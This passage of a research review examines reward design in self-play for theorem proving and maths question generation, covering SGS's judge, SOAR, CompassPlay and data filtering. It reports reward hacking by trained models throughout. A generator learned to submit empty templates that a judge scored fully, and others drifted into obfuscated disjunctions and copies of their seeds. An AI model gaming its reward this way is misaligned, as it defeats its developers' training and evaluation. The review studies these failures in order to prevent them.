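The quality of the judge also matters. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), small models trained against judges that, like the one in SGS, stayed fixed. Late in training, the strongest judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accepted about half of the wrong answers, and the others accepted between 76% and 99%. The SGS judge also has 7 billion parameters, and it was originally trained to write proofs rather than assess statements.

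*Debate as Reward* (2026) describes a case closer to conjecturing, in which a generator proposed research ideas and a judge compared each one with the abstract of a real paper. The generator learned to output an empty template with phrases such as "your answer here". The judge filled in the missing idea from the abstract and gave the template full marks. The average reward stayed near zero for six passes through the data, then rose to almost 1 by the eleventh. The researchers discovered the trick by reading samples with full marks. The SGS judge might make a similar mistake, because it sees the target beside the conjecture and could fill in a connection that the conjecture doesn't provide.

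Which flaw a model exploits depends partly on its initial behavior. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied how often a model produced each kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepted it. Exploitation occurred in 12 of their 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first flaw exploited was the one with the highest product. They had first trained the models to produce the bad answers occasionally. Without this preparation, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps.

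Before self-play, designers could therefore measure how often the untrained generator writes each kind of obfuscation and how often the judge lets it through. Even rare kinds matter in a long run. If about a third of the SGS targets remain unsolved, the generator writes more than 200,000 conjectures in 200 rounds. A kind that appears once in 1,000 conjectures would then appear more than 200 times, even if training never made it more common. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, the first exploited patterns had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before exploitation set in.

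Exploitation can also start late or not at all. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately biased judges, for example toward certain words or toward answers that praise themselves. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. Zhou found similar variation between repeated runs with a Gemma model, with the judge's acceptance rate significantly inflated in three of five. One stable SGS run is therefore limited evidence that the judge will resist exploitation, particularly over longer training.

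### Using the judge as a filter, or training it

The judge in SGS affects only the generator's reward. The prover still trains on its proof of an ugly conjecture that the judge scored zero, as long as it proved the conjecture in at most half of its attempts. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) compared changes to the rewards with changes to what enters the training data, in self-play on two programming tasks. Removing the check on the data caused irreversible collapse under every reward the researchers tried. SGS never removes its closest counterpart to that check, Lean's proof checker, but the result is a reason to test the judge as a filter on the prover's training data too.

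Chen and Li propose a remedy that needs no judge. They define a measure of diversity for a collection of theorems, and an algorithm that chooses new conjectures to increase it. The algorithm estimates how similar two linked theorems are by comparing how random walks along the links spread out from each. Choosing conjectures this way would discourage a generator from writing many variants of one long disjunction. However, diversity alone does not make a conjecture relevant to a target, and the variant of SGS without targets shows that irrelevant conjectures can be of little help.

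Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen judge is probably not enough for the hardest problems, because the kind of conjecture that helps will change as the prover improves. They suggest training the judge on the prover's later results. If the prover solves a target soon after training on a conjecture written for it, that conjecture would count as a good example.

A trained judge needs a reliable signal to learn from. In *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025), the judge scores questions for quality, gives unsolvable or contradictory ones low marks, and is itself trained along with the generator and solver. An important part of its reward is for writing scores that a program can read, which keeps the system running but doesn't make the scores more accurate.

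The signal Bailey and colleagues suggest is closer to what matters, but timing alone can mislead. They found that the prover trains on more conjectures for a target as it gets closer to solving it, which they would expect if the conjectures help. The same pattern would appear if the conjectures did nothing, because a prover that is improving at a type of problem starts to prove both the target and the related conjectures, and it proves the easier conjectures first. A judge trained on this pattern could learn to reward conjectures that merely resemble targets the prover was about to solve anyway.

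## Rewarding a conjecture for what the prover learns from it

A prover can learn very different things from two conjectures with the same solve rate. Suppose it proves each in one attempt out of eight. One is a lemma whose proof uses a substitution that many unsolved targets also need. The other is a list of twenty alternatives joined by "or", only one of which holds. A reward equal to the prover's failure rate is 0.875 for both, although only the lemma is likely to help with the targets.

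Some researchers therefore reward learning value, which is the prover's improvement on a set of reference problems after it trains on the conjecture. They measure the improvement as a gain in accuracy or as a fall in loss, a number that is low when the model gives a high probability to a correct solution. If L(θ) is the loss on the reference problems for a prover with parameters θ, and training on conjecture x changes the parameters to θ′, the learning value of x is

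V(x) = L(θ) − L(θ′).

A false or independent conjecture has no proof, so it scores zero as long as the prover trains only on accepted proofs. An obfuscated conjecture scores well only if its proof helps with the reference problems. The SGS judge has to predict from the conjecture's wording whether it will help, whereas learning value depends on how training on the proof affects the prover.

### Training a copy and measuring the gain

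The most direct method is to train a copy of the solver and test the copy on reference problems. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, did this for mathematics problems in English with a system called SOAR. The generator and solver both started as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The reference problems came from sets of problems that this model had failed to solve in all 128 attempts, and the generator never saw them.

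In each round, the generator writes groups of 64 questions with answers. A copy of the solver trains on one group for 10 steps, then attempts 64 of the hard problems. The group's reward is the copy's accuracy minus the original solver's accuracy, averaged over four repeated training runs. The program then discards the copies unless the recent average reward exceeds 0.01, a gain of less than one problem out of 64. In that case, it keeps one of the best group's copies as the new solver.

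To test SOAR's questions, Sundaram and colleagues trained fresh solvers on the hard problems together with the groups of questions that had led to a new solver. On held-out hard problems from the MATH collection, solvers trained on the hard problems alone solved 9.6% within 32 attempts. Adding the questions raised this by 9.3 percentage points, while sampling four times as many attempts during training raised it by 2.8. On HARP, another competition collection, the questions added 4.2 points.

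The researchers also trained generators with a reward of 1 − s for questions with a solve rate s above zero, which is the failure reward with a solve-rate floor. These generators' questions helped less on average, and those from one of the three produced little or no progress. The questions were also less varied. The estimated number of distinct ideas in 128 questions was 35 for the untrained generator, 32 and 35 for SOAR's generators, and 11 for the failure-reward generators.

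This is good evidence for rewarding learning value, but it doesn't come from Lean, and no checker verified the answers.

Rewarding measured gains did not remove wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as a judge, rated the solutions fully correct for only 32.8% of SOAR's selected questions, compared with 55% for the failure-reward generators. One question was to find "the value of x" given only f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1), with 2 as the answer. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a question's structure matters more to a stuck solver than the correctness of its answer.

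SOAR's main drawback is the amount of compute it needs. Each run took 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, for a 3-billion-parameter model. All 64 questions in a group also receive the same reward, so a pointless question is rewarded whenever the rest of its group is useful.

### Estimating the gain from gradients

*CompassPlay* uses gradients to score each conjecture separately, without trial training. A gradient lists, for each model parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. Training lowers the loss by moving the parameters a small step against the gradient.

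Let g be the gradient of the loss on a conjecture's verified proof, and r the gradient of the loss on the reference solutions. If the prover takes a step of size η against g, the reference loss falls by approximately

η⟨g, r⟩ = η(g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + …).

This approximates the learning value for one small step. The generator's reward is the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

cos(g, r) = ⟨g, r⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖r‖).

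The cosine similarity of two gradients is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of the gradients' lengths. A gradient's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The similarity is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Dividing by the lengths stops a conjecture from earning a higher reward just because its gradient is large. Suppose a model has two parameters and r = (1, 0). A conjecture with gradient (1, 0) has a dot product with r of 1 and a cosine of 1. Another with gradient (5, 12) has a dot product of 5 but a cosine of 0.38, because its gradient points mostly in another direction. Obscure wording might produce such a gradient if it makes the proof surprising to the prover.

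But the cosine also ignores how much the prover would learn. A conjecture that the prover has nearly mastered may have a tiny gradient and still score close to 1. The study therefore keeps limits on the solve rate, and in Lean it uses the limits from SGS.

The researchers first tested the reward on self-play with Python programs, using 32 mathematics problems with known solutions as the reference. Over three runs, average accuracy was 1.5 points higher than with the failure reward on coding tests and 2.7 points higher on mathematics tests. The coding result is more reliable, because the mathematics scores varied much more between runs. Computing the gradients slowed training, and when each method had 69 GPU-hours, the leads shrank to about 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 points on mathematics.

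The study also reports higher accuracy than SOAR with less compute, but this comparison is weak evidence about SOAR itself. The researchers had to rebuild SOAR with several changes and ran it for 20 rounds, compared with up to 200 in the original. Their version ended with lower accuracy than the untrained model.

### A small lead in Lean

The Lean experiment used the 3,323 target problems from SGS, with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B as both generator and prover. Unlike SGS, it prompted the generator with a seed, a target the prover had already solved. The reference gradient came from the prover's proof of that seed, so the reward measured alignment with the gradient of a solved problem. This is a less direct measure of how much a conjecture helps the prover learn to solve unsolved targets than the coding reward was of its own goal.

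After 150 iterations, the prover had solved 2,031 targets with the final version of the reward, which also includes a factor for novelty, and 2,010 with the plain failure reward. The final version reached 2,010 after 93 iterations and 2,787 GPU-hours, 40% fewer GPU-hours than the 4,652 used with the failure reward.

The saving in iterations looks larger than the difference in results because progress was slow by then. The leading run solved 21 more targets in its last 57 iterations, so a lead of 21 targets translates into a saving of dozens of iterations. With one run per method, a lead of that size could be due to chance.

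*CompassPlay* also tests the SGS reward but presents the result only as a curve, without a final count. This run does not test the original SGS, because the generator saw solved seeds instead of unsolved targets.

The study also doesn't show whether the plain failure reward led to obfuscation again. It reports how often conjectures copied their seeds, but not the conjectures' length or how many used "or". In Bailey and colleagues' 200-round run, the drift into disjunctions began about halfway through, so 150 iterations may have been long enough for it to appear.

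### Copies of the seed

With the cosine reward alone, the generator learned to copy its seed. If the seed is 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)², the same inequality with y in place of x has almost the same proof and almost the same gradient, so its cosine is close to 1. By iteration 75, 96% of eligible conjectures were near-copies. In an audit at iteration 39, 77.5% were identical to their seeds apart from names and spacing, compared with 0.27% under the failure reward.

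The researchers then multiplied the cosine by a novelty factor:

reward = cos(g, r) × (1 − J),

where J is the number of distinct tokens that the conjecture and seed share, divided by the number that appear in either. An exact copy has J = 1 and earns nothing. The copy rate then stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 to iteration 150.

| Reward | Copy rate at iteration 115 | Average lead over the failure reward, in targets solved |
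|---|---|---|
| Cosine alone | 71% | +3.1 |
| Novelty alone | 0% | −7.9 |
| Cosine × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

The leads are averages over iterations 15 to 115. Even the generator that mostly copied did slightly better than the one rewarded for prover failure. Extra practice on solved problems may help, or differences of a few targets may be noise.

The novelty factor may also reward padding. Suppose a seed has 20 distinct tokens, and the generator copies it and adds a redundant assumption containing 20 new tokens. J falls from 1 to 0.5. If the old proof still works and the cosine stays near 1, the padded copy gets a reward of about 0.5, while a plain copy gets 0. This follows from the formula, but the study does not report whether it happened.

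Keeping the reference problems out of the prompt prevents direct copying. SOAR and the coding version of CompassPlay both do this. In early tests, Sundaram and colleagues noticed that a generator given sample questions often copied them. But hiding the problems has a drawback, because in the SGS experiments, showing the generator an unsolved target helped the prover more than adding the judge did.

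### Why learning value needs a verified proof

A reward based on gradients could be high for false statements if it were computed on unverified proofs. For example, `nlinarith [h0]` proves that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x from 0 to 1. The version for x from −1 to 1 is false, but a prover may well try the same line on it, which Lean would reject. The gradient of the loss on that attempt would still resemble the gradient for the real proof, because the statements and proof texts are nearly the same. The false statement could then get a cosine close to 1.

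*CompassPlay* therefore computes the candidate gradient only from verified proofs, using up to four per conjecture. It keeps the solve-rate floor, which fits the definition of learning value because the prover has nothing to learn from a theorem it failed to prove in that round.

If the generator supplied a witness proof, the prover could learn from it. But a reward for learning value would probably still be small for the earlier statements about factors of large numbers, since memorizing one number's factor doesn't help with ordinary target problems.

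### Filtering the training data

Self-play also depends on which tasks enter the training data. In the *Survive or Collapse* experiments, a generator wrote a short program with an input, and a solver predicted the output. The generator's reward was 1 − s, with no floor. A filter admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice, so every admitted task had a known answer, much like a theorem with a witness proof.

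The researchers trained some solvers on whether their answers were correct, and others on how often their answers agreed with each other. They used Python and a small artificial language in which each program outputs the same integer every time it runs.

| Solver's reward | Filter | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| Correct answers | On | 71% | 61% |
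| Agreement | On | 67% | 60–63% |
| Correct answers | Off | Below 1% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | Off | Below 1% | 18–38% |

Without the filter, solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Giving the generator access to the true outputs sped this up, apparently because the generator's cleaner programs were easier to agree on. In Python, even solvers rewarded for correct answers failed, because the data filled up with programs whose output changed from run to run. In the artificial language, which rules out such programs, these solvers stayed near their starting accuracy.

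Lean is closer to the artificial language, since its checker gives a definite verdict on each proof.

The filter has to be strict. When it let through 5% of invalid programs, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy barely changed, so test scores alone would not have revealed the problem this early. When the filter let through 40%, test accuracy on the task fell to 0.4%.

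The study concludes that a strict filter is enough for stability. That conclusion does not extend to obfuscation, because the filter checks only whether a task is valid, and the provable disjunctions in SGS would have passed an equivalent filter. The study describes the SGS judge and its own filter as separate measures that could work together.

### A growth theorem for conjectures that are already theorems

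Chen and Li prove that self-play can make the number of theorems a prover can prove grow exponentially. In their model, the generator takes a random step from one theorem to a linked one in a network. The network contains only theorems, so the generator can't write a false or independent statement.

The result rests on five assumptions:

- Training starts from theorems with known proofs.
- After training on a collection of theorems with known proofs, the prover has a success rate of at least p on all but a small share ε of them.
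- The success rates for two linked theorems differ by at most p/2.
- The generator can find all the theorems linked to a given one.
- The network is infinite, and every finite group of theorems has many links leading out of it.

If the prover has a success rate of at least p on a theorem, it has a success rate of at least p/2 on every linked theorem. With p = 1/2, the rate on a linked theorem is at least 1/4, so eight attempts find a proof at least about 90% of the time. In each round, the prover trains on the new proofs, and the next round starts from the newly proved theorems.

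For the simplest random walk, let κ be a number such that at least a fraction 1/κ of the link ends in any finite group belong to links that leave it. The guaranteed minimum number of provable theorems then grows each round by a factor of

((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))².

With κ = 2 and ε = 0.05, this is about 1.18, or 18% growth per round. The formula no longer guarantees growth if ε is above 1/(2κ²), which is 0.125 here.

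In the theorem's model, the generator follows a fixed random walk and receives no reward, so the theorem does not cover a generator that learns from a failure reward. A real generator that sometimes wrote false statements could still fit the model if the program discarded them and the remaining theorems followed the same random walk. A failure reward would change that walk by steering the generator towards statements that are hard for the prover.

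The theorem also counts padded theorems the same as deep ones. Chen and Li acknowledge that a prover's knowledge can grow through many closely related theorems, such as ever more complicated arithmetic problems, so they propose a diversity measure.
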